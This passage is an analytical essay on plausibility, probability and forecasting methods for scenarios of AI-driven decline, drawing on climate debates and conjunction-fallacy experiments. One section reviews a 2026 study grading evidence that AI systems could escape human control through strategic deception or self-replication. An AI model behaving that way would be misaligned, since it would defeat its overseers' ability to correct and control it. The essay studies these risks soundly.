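Eidinow and Ramirez, in *The Aesthetics of Story-telling as a Technology of the Plausible*, recount the history of the word "plausibility", drawing on Ramírez and Selin's survey in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*. In 1558 it could mean a disposition to approve, and it has kept its association with what merely appears believable. "Probability" began to separate from "plausibility" at the end of the seventeenth century, when John Locke and others used "probability" for inferences from incomplete evidence. Probability later became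 something to calculate. Then followers of Thomas Bayes used the term for degrees of belief, which brought the two ideas closer together again.

Ramírez and Selin object to treating probability and plausibility as an either/or choice. As Derbyshire summarises their argument, people who prefer probability also tend to prefer numbers, prediction and science, while people who prefer plausibility favour words, think prediction impossible and regard scenario planning as an art. These preferences don't have to go together. Somebody can write a vivid story to find out what might go wrong, and separately estimate how likely its ending is. Ramírez and Selin are right to call for more combinations, though that doesn't settle which one suits a particular purpose.

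Eidinow and Ramirez argue that people find a story plausible partly because its style and content fit their culture's sense of what is right. One person tells a story, another objects, and the first revises it until both accept it. Their main example comes from Herodotus. When the Persians invaded Greece, the oracle at Delphi told the Athenians to trust in their "wooden walls". Professional interpreters took this to mean the fleet and expected a defeat. The general Themistocles agreed that it meant the fleet but predicted a victory, which the Athenians later won at Salamis. Most Athenians had accepted his reading because it let them act bravely.

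In their other example, scientists warned that a four-foot rise in the sea would put most of Miami Beach under water, but leading Florida politicians dismissed such warnings and builders kept putting up apartment blocks. Eidinow and Ramirez suggest that people found the scientists' story too ugly to be plausible. This is a convincing account of how people respond to stories, but it would be a very bad standard for judging scenarios, because it would count the warning as defective for being unwelcome. Their explanation also means that the bias can run in either direction. A well-told story of AI-driven decline may seem too likely because everything in it fits together, or not likely enough because nobody wants it to happen.

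Shackle tried to formalize plausibility as lack of surprise. In his theory, a person imagines an outcome and asks how surprised they would be if it happened while they still saw the world as they do now. The answer ranges from no surprise, for something perfectly possible, to complete astonishment.

Suppose a finance ministry is deciding whether to keep relying on income tax as AI takes over more work. Officials imagine the gains and losses each policy could bring, and consider how large each would be and how much it would surprise them. A £200 billion fall in revenue that would astonish them may hold their attention less than a £50 billion shortfall that would hardly surprise them. For each policy, they pick out the gain and the loss that hold their attention most, then choose between policies by comparing these pairs.

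Surprise differs from probability in that several rival outcomes can all be completely unsurprising, and adding another does not change how surprising the others are. Extra detail still should not make a story more plausible when plausibility is judged by surprise. A story happens only if every part of it happens, so a consistent person must be at least as surprised by the whole as by its most surprising part.

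However, a story of decline in twenty ordinary steps can remain unsurprising, and so plausible in Shackle's sense, yet have a negligible probability. On a given Tuesday it might rain at nine, and you might get a seat on the train, have soup for lunch and get a call from your sister in the evening. Nothing about that day would surprise you, but a description of it written a year in advance would almost certainly have been wrong. Shackle's scale also barely distinguishes an outcome with a 60% chance from one with a 15% chance, since neither would astonish anybody, though a government might want to spend very different sums on preventing them.

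**Plausibility as quality of evidence.** Another approach is to set aside how anybody feels about a story and grade the evidence. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. They grade plausibility by how good the evidence is and which way it points:

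| Quality of evidence | Evidence supports the risk | Evidence against the risk |
|---|---|---|
| High | Highly plausible | Highly implausible |
| Low | Weakly plausible | Weakly implausible |
| Very low | Speculative | Speculative |

Three of the authors independently rated each study on whether it measured what it was supposed to, whether it covered all of that, and whether the result would carry over to real use. They rated each of these "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient". A finding was speculative if it received any "insufficient" rating, weakly plausible or implausible if most ratings were "caution", and highly plausible or implausible if most were "reasonable". The authors then combined the studies of each property, and called the property speculative if the evidence conflicted and neither side prevailed.

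Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible. Autonomous replication was rated speculative because the two studies of it disagreed, and situational awareness, a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was rated weakly implausible. The paper describes loss of control overall as "weakly plausible" and stresses that this is "not a probability estimate". A weak grade means that the tests have flaws, and the danger they test for might be large or small.

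This is much clearer than asking whether a story is coherent, and other people can check the grades. But the paper describes the properties as necessary contributors to loss of control, and if every one really is necessary, the case for the whole can't be stronger than the case for the weakest. The paper doesn't combine the grades formally, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties work together, so its overall verdict is only a summary of the evidence. It also notes that researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous abilities realistically without taking unacceptable risks. Some dangers might therefore not earn a high grade until they had happened. The systems assessed date from mid-2025 or earlier.

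Uuk and colleagues also leave out passive loss of control, in which people hand over more and more decisions because of competition or trust in AI. This is a gap for stories of slow decline, because passive loss of control is the part of the subject closest to gradual disempowerment. Assessing it would need evidence about firms, voters and governments as well as tests of AI systems.

### Objections to plausibility, and the replies

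Because "plausible" has so many meanings, two planners can call the same story plausible and mean different things. Wack ran into this problem early on, when he let his team consider any scenario that logic could not rule out and ended up with too many to be useful. The school usually replies that planners settle what counts as plausible by talking with the people who will use the stories. These conversations can expose weak links in the reasoning, but they can also reproduce the group's prejudices, as happened when NASA's managers judged private spaceflight.

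A critic might also say that plausibility is only probability without a number. The mining company's planners stopped at an interest rate of 15%, presumably because they thought 40% too unlikely to consider. The participants who gave Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues much the same extremes for "plausible" as for "probable" seem to have made no distinction. Shackle's defenders can reply that the two ideas follow different rules, since plausibilities don't have to add up to a fixed total. That is true in theory, but in practice planners seem to use plausibility as a minimum below which a future isn't worth a story, and it is hard to see what sets that minimum if likelihood has no part in it. Every long story would fail the minimum if it applied to the whole story, so it has to apply to the separate steps or to the general kind of future the story represents.

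The most serious worry is that the school asks scenario writers for coherence, which may mislead readers. Cornelius and colleagues define scenarios as "coherent and credible" stories, and coherence may make a combination of events seem more likely than its parts. Derbyshire acknowledges that details can make a story more plausible but less probable. He takes this as support for Shackle, because it suggests that people actually decide by plausibility. But people also misjudge probabilities, so a method that relies on plausibility needs some protection against that error.

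The intuitive-logics school presents scenarios in sets so that readers don't mistake a plausible story for a probable one. A manager who reads a convincing story about an oil shortage, then an equally convincing one about a glut, learns how easy it is to make a story convincing. This is a good answer in principle, but only experiments can show whether it works. It depends on people reading all the stories and on the stories ending differently. Three accounts of AI-driven decline that differ only in which institution fails first would make decline seem more certain.

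Cornelius and colleagues, economists at Shell, say that scenario planning is not designed to choose investment projects or allocate capital, and they recommend combining it with methods for valuing the freedom to invest later. Planners are still working on such combinations. Chermack and colleagues describe one by Smit and Moraitis, which joins scenarios to game theory and option valuation because stories alone often lack the numbers a company needs to decide how much to bid for a rival or when to expand an airport.

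## The case for scenarios with probabilities

People who want probabilities attached to scenarios usually start from decisions in which a plan that suits one future would be wasteful or harmful in another. For example, a company deciding how much to bid for a rival has to weigh the futures in which the purchase would pay off against those in which it wouldn't.

Suppose a government could spend £10 billion on a tax system that would still raise money if wages collapsed, and that this would save it £100 billion if the collapse came. Leaving everything else aside, the spending is worthwhile only if the chance of a collapse is above 10%. Ministers who decline to estimate that chance still have to decide whether to spend the money. A story about falling wages may help them see which taxes would fail first, but it doesn't show whether a collapse is likely enough to justify the spending.

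Intuitive-logics planners would look for a policy that works tolerably in every story. If a cheap one exists, they don't need probabilities, but often there isn't one. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) discusses four futures for China in 2050 that RAND had published, ranging from "Triumphant China", which dominates most fields, to "Imploding China", which faces an existential crisis. A strategy for dealing with a dominant rival has little in common with one for dealing with a collapsing state. A country that prepared for every imaginable threat would have little money left for anything else.

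### Weights that readers supply themselves

Readers judge how likely a scenario is even when its author gives no probability. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) draws on more than 100 scenario projects, mostly at the research institute Battelle. Millett found that teams and executives favoured the scenarios they considered "most interesting", which tended to reflect company culture and wishful thinking. Probabilities made them look at likely futures they would have preferred to ignore.

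Jefferson had the opposite experience at Shell, where assigning probabilities led people to neglect the unlikely futures. Both men may be right, because a manager can ignore a future for being unlikely or for being unwelcome. Neither reports a controlled comparison. Millett also had a professional interest in the method he recommends, since he managed the rewriting of Battelle's software for it.

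His other main argument is that people who give probabilities have to explain their judgments. Two colleagues who agree that a story is plausible can move on, but if one gives it 30% and the other 5%, they have to find out why. Opponents count this as a drawback, because teams can usually agree on what is plausible but rarely on probabilities, and arguing about them may weaken the team's sense of common purpose. But the disagreement existed before anyone mentioned a number, and the decision may depend on it.

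Battelle built probabilities into its scenarios from the start. A team listed up to 24 descriptors, which were trends or issues relevant to its question, and gave each one two to four possible outcomes by a target year. Experts assigned each outcome a starting probability, then filled in a cross-impact matrix that recorded how much each outcome would raise or lower the chance of every other. A computer program used the matrix to push the starting probabilities up to 1 or down to 0, which produced definite combinations of outcomes. The program then sorted these combinations into scenarios by how often they came up.

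Twenty-four descriptors with three outcomes each allow about 282 billion combinations, compared with four in a two-by-two grid, so the program may find futures that nobody on the team would have thought of. But its counts only summarize the experts' judgments. If all the experts missed the same connection, it will be missing from the results too, and a scenario that appears in 30% of the results does not necessarily have a 30% chance of happening.

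Millett recommends adding probabilities to scenarios if a team has enough time and money, understands that the numbers express judgement, and works for managers who trust quantitative methods. These conditions are sensible for a company, but someone who publishes a story can't choose readers who meet them.

### The climate dispute

Climate researchers have argued for longer than AI researchers about whether scenarios should have probabilities. They study a similar kind of risk, since warming builds up over decades and how far it goes depends partly on how people respond to it.

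In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions. Its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* gave none of them a probability and stated that there was no "best-guess" scenario. The panel then used the scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C over the century, but could not say which part of that range was more likely. According to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), the 5.8°C upper end, up from 3.5°C in the previous range, caused a controversy, partly because some of the combinations that lead to high emissions, such as rapid growth in both population and income per person, seemed less likely than others.

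The climatologist Schneider (2001) argued in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* that people who want to combat global warming first have to assess how likely it is. Schneider and other critics expected that users without probabilities would pick scenarios arbitrarily or assume that all were equally likely. Two months later, Grübler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had worked on the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They wanted scientists to study all the potential outcomes and "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur".

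Other researchers supplied the missing probabilities. One team put the 90% range for warming at 1.1 to 4.5°C. Another put it at 1.7 to 4.9°C, partly by treating 35 of the emissions scenarios as equally likely. Both results suggest that the top degree or so of the panel's range was improbable. But equal weighting is itself a judgement about probability, and not a very good one, because the result depends on how many scenarios of each kind were written. If 10 out of 40 scenarios have very high emissions, equal weighting gives that outcome a 25% chance. Adding ten more variants of the same kind raises the chance to 40% without any new evidence about the future.

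Those who refused to give probabilities had a serious case. According to the IPCC, its report's lead authors agreed unanimously that no method of assigning probabilities to a 100-year climate forecast was well enough accepted to pass review. Grübler and others also doubted that anyone could give reliable probabilities for social and economic trends after 2050. The researchers Dessai and Hulme took a position in between. They accepted that any single scenario has a vanishingly small probability, but thought people could reasonably judge one cluster of similar futures more or less likely than another. On this view, a probability should be attached to an outcome such as "emissions double by 2100", not to the story that illustrates it.

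Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) proposed an alternative to consensus probabilities in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*. In the usual procedure, which they call "predict-then-act", experts first settle the probabilities and policymakers then choose the option with the best expected result. They thought this unsuitable under deep uncertainty, when people don't know or can't agree on how the system works, how likely its inputs are, or how to value the outcomes.

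They would begin with a policy instead. An analyst simulates it in thousands of different futures and separates those where it does well from those where it does badly. Policymakers then look for cheap ways to protect themselves against the bad ones. The analyst works out how probable the remaining dangers would have to be for a different policy to be better.

Because of the last step, the two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Lempert and colleagues reject an agreed probability for every important input, but they still want a few probabilities for the risks that a policy leaves open. In the tax example, they would ask whether the chance of a wage collapse is above 10%, but would not need to choose between 22% and 31%. They also admit that their method involves judgement, since somebody has to choose which futures to simulate.

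As the critics had expected, readers decided for themselves which scenario was likely. The New Republic's *One More Reply to Bradford Plumer* responds to a blogger who believed that only the most fossil-intensive scenario "reasonably tracks real world emissions growth", although the IPCC considered its main scenarios "equally sound". Even Schneider, in *The worst-case scenario*, later called the fossil-intensive scenario "business as usual". In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters wrote about the highest of the pathways that had replaced these scenarios. They considered it an unlikely, high-risk future and complained that many experts and journalists had presented it as business as usual. A published probability would not have prevented every misuse, but readers could have checked the "business as usual" label against it.

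Morgan, an engineer who has collected expert judgements on climate and energy for many years, criticises the use of detailed storylines as well as the lack of probabilities. He argues that most people find a scenario more probable as its author adds detail, and then find it harder to think of other ways the same outcome could happen. If so, a set of vivid stories could narrow readers' view of the future.

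Storylines have a use that probabilities can't easily replace. A storyline keeps a scenario's assumptions consistent with each other and makes modellers think more creatively (van Vuuren 2008). In a fully probabilistic projection, modellers give the most important inputs probability distributions, draw a value for each, run the model, and repeat this many times to see how often each result appears. If they draw population and income separately when the two affect each other, they wrongly treat them as independent.

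Scenarios with probabilities can be more useful for some decisions than any storyline. In *Representing uncertainty in climate change scenarios*, New and Hulme considered a single scenario with no probability to be of little use for studies of risk and adaptation. A water company deciding how large a reservoir to build, for example, needs to know how often a river is likely to run too low. The IPCC describes a study that estimated the probabilities of low flows in the Thames by combining several sources of uncertainty, including emissions and the choice of climate model. Differences between climate models mattered most, which also showed researchers where better evidence would help.

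### Joining long stories to short questions

Scoblic and Tetlock want to use probabilities without asking anyone to estimate the probability of a whole scenario. Tetlock, a psychologist, has run large forecasting tournaments. He and Scoblic accept that even the best forecasters do little better than guessing about events three to five years away. They also think policymakers need more than forecasts. A forecaster can estimate how likely Vladimir Putin is to leave power within two years, but policymakers also need to know how his departure would affect relations with the United States.

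Under their proposal, planners first describe several distant futures in the usual way and work backwards from each to what would have led to it. They then look for signposts that would be observable within the next few years and turn these into a cluster of questions for forecasters.

Each question has to pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that somebody who could see the future could answer it without asking for clarification. "Will China threaten American interests?" fails, because people disagree about what counts as a threat or an interest. For "Triumphant China", Scoblic and Tetlock suggested asking whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, and whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. Neither happened. They also suggested asking when a Chinese television network would have a larger audience in Africa than Voice of America.

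Forecasters give each question a probability and update it as news comes in. If all the forecasts in a cluster move in the same direction, policymakers have a reason to reconsider their strategy before any of the events happens. When events settle the questions, planners revise the scenarios and write new ones.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why the choice of questions matters. Suppose planners think there is a 30% chance that a country is heading for a future in which its government no longer depends on workers. They ask whether taxes on wages will fall below a certain share of revenue by 2030. They put the chance of this at 60% if the country is heading that way and 20% if it isn't, so the overall probability is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32. If the share does fall below that level, their 30% estimate should rise to 0.18 / 0.32, or about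 56%. If it doesn't, their estimate should fall to about 18%.

The planners can also update their estimate before 2030. If new evidence about taxes leads forecasters to raise the question's probability from 32% to 50%, the planners' estimate for the scenario should rise to about 37%, halfway between the 56% they would give it after a yes and the 18% after a no. If the first question resolves yes, a second result in the scenario's favour could raise the estimate from 56% to 79%, provided the second question is equally informative and independent of the first, given which future the country is heading for. A reworded version of the wage-tax question would leave the estimate at 56%, which is why Scoblic and Tetlock want the questions in a cluster to be diverse.

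They expect several benefits over the lists of warning signs that intelligence agencies have long used. Precise questions make it harder to reinterpret events afterwards, and questions that could count against a scenario help correct the tendency to notice only evidence for it. A varied set of questions also keeps analysts from reading too much into a single sign. They think the greatest advantage is that a change in the forecasts can serve as a warning before anything has happened.

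However, the method still requires a long-range judgement, only at a different step. Somebody has to decide that falling wage taxes are three times as likely if the feared future is coming as if it isn't, and no tournament can check that figure soon. Wage taxes might also fall in a country that automated its economy and shared the profits generously. A good cluster for slow decline would need questions that distinguish those two futures, such as whether people who lose their wages receive another income that they have the power to defend.

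RAND has since worked with the forecasting platform Metaculus on a fuller version, which Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman describe in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. A team first decides on the topic and who will use the results, then breaks its scenarios into drivers, subdrivers and signals. It turns the signals into questions and keeps those with the highest value of information, whose answers would most improve a decision. The team then feeds forecasters' probabilities and reasons back into the scenarios, and re-examines its assumptions when an answer is unexpected. Finally, it briefs policymakers and repeats the process on a schedule that matches their planning calendar.

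### Weighting scenarios about AI

Two publications from 2026 apply these ideas to AI, and they differ over how much probabilities matter. In the RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise planners not to spend time debating precise probabilities. They point out that governments prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios and concentrating on futures that are plausible, consequential and difficult, especially those nobody has prepared for.

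This is good advice once a government has decided which dangers to take seriously, but governments have the staff to plan for only a small fraction of the futures that are plausible and consequential. Choosing among those futures usually involves at least a rough idea of how likely each one is.

Sarma and colleagues still want forecasters to give probabilities, but in answer to conditional questions, because officials can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether anything they do would change it. A minister might ask for the probability that wages fall below a quarter of national income by 2040 if the country taxes automated businesses heavily, and the probability if it doesn't. If the answers were 22% and 30%, the tax would seem to reduce the risk by eight percentage points.

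Forecasters would have to read such a question carefully. Governments may be more likely to introduce the tax when wages are already falling, so a wage collapse could be more likely in countries with the tax even if the tax helps. The minister needs to know what effect the tax would have if this government introduced it from its present position.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) puts more emphasis on quantification. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, it reports that writers on catastrophic AI risk have become better at developing scenarios but have few methods for assigning them probabilities or comparing their importance. Researchers often write scenarios and estimate risks separately, so they tend to quantify whatever they have data for, and their scenarios do little to help policymakers decide which danger to deal with first.

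One approach combines scenarios with probabilities. Researchers choose representative scenarios, such as a type of cyberattack, and use past cases to estimate the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt gets through every step, and the damage if it does. They then ask experts how much AI would change each estimate, and sample repeatedly from the experts' ranges to get a distribution of annual damage.

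This would be hard to apply to a slow loss of human influence. A cyberattack has a beginning, a series of steps and a victim, and researchers can count past attacks. Jackson and colleagues don't cover the displacement of workers, though they think some of their methodological questions may apply to it. They also discuss Bayesian networks, diagrams that link causes to effects and attach a conditional probability to each link. A standard network can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent lobbying that raises profits which then pay for more lobbying. This is a considerable limitation for the gradual disempowerment thesis, which relies heavily on feedback. Extended versions can include feedback, but they require more estimates, and there is little data on slow decline to base them on.

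The experts at the workshop suspected that, even in better-studied areas, many current models give only a lower bound on risk because modellers can cover only a fraction of the possible scenarios. A low total risk estimate may therefore mean either that the danger is small or that the modellers have left most of it out.

### False precision

A probability can look more exact than the reasoning behind it. Lempert and colleagues use the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's phrase "fallacy of misplaced concreteness" for the tendency to take any probability distribution as a true indicator of what is likely to happen. Saying that gradual disempowerment has a 23.7% chance of occurring by 2060 invites this mistake.

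But precise numbers are not always spurious, and researchers can test whether they are. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) did this with 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament. Rounding the probabilities into broader categories, of the kind that analysts express with words such as "likely", consistently made the forecasts less accurate, so the finer distinctions contained real information. The tournament's questions had clear answers that arrived fairly soon, however, so this is much weaker evidence for the value of precise probabilities in forecasts for 2060.

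For distant and poorly defined risks, giving a range is often more honest than giving a single figure, and a range may be enough to make a decision. If credible estimates of the probability of a wage collapse run from 15% to 40%, the government with the £10 billion plan should go ahead, since the whole range is above 10%. If they run from 2% to 40%, the disagreement affects the decision, and ministers would have a reason to pay for better evidence or look for a cheaper measure that would be worthwhile even at 2%.

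Ranges can also mislead, since experts routinely make them too narrow. Lempert and colleagues cite an estimate of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide that had a much wider spread than the IPCC's long-standing range. Readers also need to know what a range represents. "Ten to 40%" might be the spread of opinion among several experts or one person's uncertainty about their own estimate. The IPCC's warming range of 1.4 to 5.8°C was instead the span of results from its models and scenarios.

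Adding detail to a model may make false precision worse. Jackson and colleagues note that a model with five parameters has ten pairs of parameters that might be related, while one with ten parameters has 45. Most modellers assume the parameters are independent, which is seldom justified. The workshop's participants therefore saw merit in simpler models and in combining several weak sources of evidence to get an estimate accurate to within about a factor of ten. Two models that give different estimates of the annual damage may still rank three safety measures in the same order, and a government that can afford only one measure mainly needs the ranking.

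A range can't make up for a badly defined question. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two milestones sound alike, but their median dates are 69 years apart. Changing how a question was framed could also move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stayed the same.

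## Experiments on how detail changes the judged likelihood of a story

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether detail makes an event seem more probable, as Morgan believes it does in climate storylines. In a typical experiment, people judge how likely a short statement is, and how likely a longer one is that adds something to it. The longer statement can't be more probable than the short one, so rating it higher is a mistake whatever the true probabilities are.

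### Details that fit a description

Tversky and Kahneman told 142 undergraduates about Linda, a single, outspoken and very bright woman of 31. She had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% of the students chose the second answer, which must be wrong because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

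The students seem to have judged how well each statement matched the description. Another group ranked a longer list of such statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical case, and their order was almost the same as the one people gave when ranking by probability. When the researchers left out the description and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule.

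To test whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, Tversky and Kahneman changed the short statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement. In a new group, 57% still rated the feminist version as more probable. When the researchers asked which statement people would bet on to win $10, 56% picked the feminist version, which was the worse bet.

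Training in statistics helped only when the comparison was easy to see. Doctoral students in decision science, who had taken several advanced courses, ranked the more detailed statement as more likely 85% of the time when the two statements appeared in a list with six others. Graduate students in the social sciences made the same mistake 36% of the time when they rated the statements in a version that made the comparison more obvious. Knowing the subject didn't help much. In five medical problems, practising physicians ranked an unusual symptom combined with a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone 91% of the time on average. For example, they thought a patient with a blood clot in the lung was more likely to have both partial paralysis and shortness of breath than to have partial paralysis.

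The same error appeared in a forecast about tennis. In October 1980, a few months after Björn Borg won his fifth Wimbledon title, 93 people ranked the probability of several outcomes if he reached the 1981 final. Losing the first set but winning the match was ranked as more probable than losing the first set by 72% of them, because winning the match seemed more typical of Borg.

Asking people how surprised they would be, as Shackle proposed, might not have prevented this, because feelings of surprise may break the conjunction rule too. Tversky and Kahneman point out that news that a champion has lost the first set is more surprising than news that she lost the first set but won the match.

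### Why causes are persuasive

Writers usually include an event in a scenario narrative because it explains what happens next, whereas Linda's feminism doesn't explain why she works in a bank. Such causes can mislead people about how likely a story is, even when there is no personality for them to match.

Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students that a health survey had picked Mr. F. at random from the men of British Columbia. They asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. Of these students, 58% wrongly chose the second option. For another 90 students, the second option was that Mr. F. had had a heart attack and an unrelated man, Mr. G., was over 55. Mr. G. was as likely to be over 55 as Mr. F., but his age had nothing to do with Mr. F.'s heart, and 29% chose the second option.

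Adding a motive can have a similar effect. Another group of 171 students read about Mr. P., a meek importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked the likelihood of possible conclusions of a new police investigation. For half of the students, one possible conclusion was that he had "killed one of his employees", and 23% of them ranked this above his being a drug addict. For the other half, it was that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", and 50% ranked this above drug addiction. The motive excludes killings in revenge or self-defence, so the students should have judged the second version less likely.

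In similar problems, Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tended to have this effect if it explained the act well, seemed fairly likely in itself and would not have come to mind immediately. A good step in a story of AI-driven decline often has the same qualities. Many readers will not have thought of the link between taxes and a government's concern for its citizens, but it makes sense as soon as they hear it.

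In April 1982 the researchers also asked 245 students for forecasts about events in 1983. That July they asked similar questions of 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Each person saw an outcome either alone or with a possible cause.

| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people: 3.1% |
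| Forecasters | The United States and the Soviet Union completely suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the two countries completely suspend diplomatic relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and American oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

These figures are geometric means, which stop a few very high answers from dominating the average. Adding the invasion of Poland more than tripled the estimate. Adding a rise in oil prices had a smaller effect, perhaps because anyone who imagines a large fall in oil consumption already thinks of higher prices.

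Tversky and Kahneman attribute the effect to people first estimating how likely a diplomatic break would be if Russia invaded Poland, which is easier than estimating how likely both events are together. This conditional probability may be quite high, and it raises the estimate for the combination. Some evidence comes from a version of the heart-attack problem that asked for percentages. The students who broke the rule estimated on average that 45% of the men surveyed were over 55 and had had a heart attack. A different group, asked what share of the men over 55 had had one, said 59%. So the students who made the error had not simply answered the conditional question, but their estimates may have drifted towards the answer to it.

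A long narrative encourages this mistake at every step. Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance to a collapse in wages by 2040, and a 60% chance that governments will stop responding to voters if it happens. The chance of both is 6%. But someone who has just read twenty pages about the collapse may take it as given, start from 60%, and not adjust down far enough. The reader has judged each event given the earlier ones, as the chain rule requires, but has not multiplied the probabilities.

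This way of judging also makes an outcome that needs a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that could come about in many unlikely ways. In a story of decline, each step may follow naturally from the last. Many different things could stop the decline, such as a strike, a court ruling, a technical disappointment or a stubborn minister. Each is unlikely on its own, so a reader may underestimate the chance that at least one will happen.

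### Naming the parts of a possibility

An author can also make an outcome seem more probable by listing several ways it could happen. Such a list joins its items with "or", not "and" as a story does, so the conjunction rule doesn't apply. But people often mistakenly give the same possibility a higher probability when somebody names its parts.

Support theory, which Tversky and Koehler (1994) set out in *Support Theory*, accounts for this by assuming that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. If H is the description in question and A is the alternative, then:

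Judged probability of H = support for H / (support for H + support for A)

Naming the parts of a hypothesis, which psychologists call unpacking, tends to increase the support people see for it. Unpacking may remind people of something they had overlooked, or make them pay more attention to something they already knew.

Suppose a reader wonders whether voters will have lost most of their influence by 2060. The support for this is 2 and the support against it is 8, so the judged probability is 2 / (2 + 8), or 20%. An author then names three ways it could happen: governments no longer need taxes on wages, they automate the police, or AI systems come to shape public opinion. If each has a support of 1 and "some other way" adds another 1, the total is 4 and the judged probability rises to 4 / (4 + 8), or 33%. If a second author then lists ways voters might keep their influence, and this doubles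 the support on that side to 16, the judged probability falls back to 4 / (4 + 16), or 20%.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found effects of this kind among doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital physicians at Stanford. Half of the physicians divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", which received 50% on average. The other half were given a list that separated appendicitis and two more diagnoses from "none of the above". They gave these three and "none of the above" a combined 69% on average, and gave gastroenteritis 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

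In this case unpacking may have improved the estimates, since a doctor who forgets about appendicitis will give too little probability to "none of the above". But unpacking can also produce estimates that cannot all be right. The same team told 52 physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man who had had a heart attack, and asked each of them to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for dying later within the year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer. Only one of these outcomes can happen, but the estimates add up to 164%. The physicians had given too much weight to the outcome they were asked about and too little to the other three.

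Unpacking could also change people's decisions. Medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache. Some saw five possible diagnoses listed, while others saw only sinusitis. Both groups read that many diagnoses were possible, but 32% of those who saw five would have ordered a brain scan, compared with 20% of those who saw only sinusitis.

Support theory implies that when there are only two possibilities, people's estimates for them will add up to 100%, which is not always true. It was roughly true when Redelmeier and colleagues asked some students for the chance that the heart-attack patient would survive his stay in hospital (78%) and others for the chance that he would die (21%). But in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues report experiments in which such pairs added up to more or less than 100%, and propose an extension of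 the theory.

Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at a similar level of detail. Likewise, a reader who has seen a story about AI name five routes to the loss of human influence should try to name what might stop that loss, rather than weigh the five routes against a vague hope that "something will stop it".

### Imagining and explaining an outcome

Merely imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. He reported in 1978 that people tended to predict victory for the candidate they had imagined winning.

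Derek Koehler, who later developed support theory with Tversky, reviewed studies in 1991 in which people imagined or explained a possible outcome. He argued that doing this leads people to suppose temporarily that the outcome is true. This affects how they see the problem, which evidence they look for and how they interpret it, so they become more confident that the outcome will happen. Explaining why a different outcome might happen can reduce that confidence.

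The effect depends on how easily people can imagine the outcome. In 1985 Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues told students about an invented disease. Some read about familiar symptoms such as headaches and muscle aches, and others about symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the disease made the first group think they were more likely to catch it and the second group think they were less likely to.

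Slow decline, like the inflamed liver, is hard to picture. Most people can imagine a robot with a gun more easily than a parliament whose votes no longer matter much. They may therefore underestimate the likelihood of slow decline when they read about it in general terms. A good story could correct that, but it could also raise their estimate well past what is reasonable. An experiment about an invented disease can't show which outcome is more common.

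### Disputes over the conjunction fallacy

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer accused Tversky and Kahneman of finding irrationality where there was none. One of his arguments was that probability doesn't apply to single events, so a person who thinks of probabilities only as frequencies breaks no rule by choosing the feminist bank teller. Like Shackle's objection about crucial decisions, this argument doesn't apply to probabilities that express how strongly a person believes something.

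He also argued that the mistake largely disappears when researchers ask about numbers of people. Collins points out in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* that both sides agreed about much of this. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves shown that the error rate fell from 65% to 25% when they asked how many of 100 men had had a heart attack, and how many were both over 55 and had had one. It fell to 11% when people first estimated how many of the men were over 55. Asking for numbers seems to help people see that one group lies inside the other.

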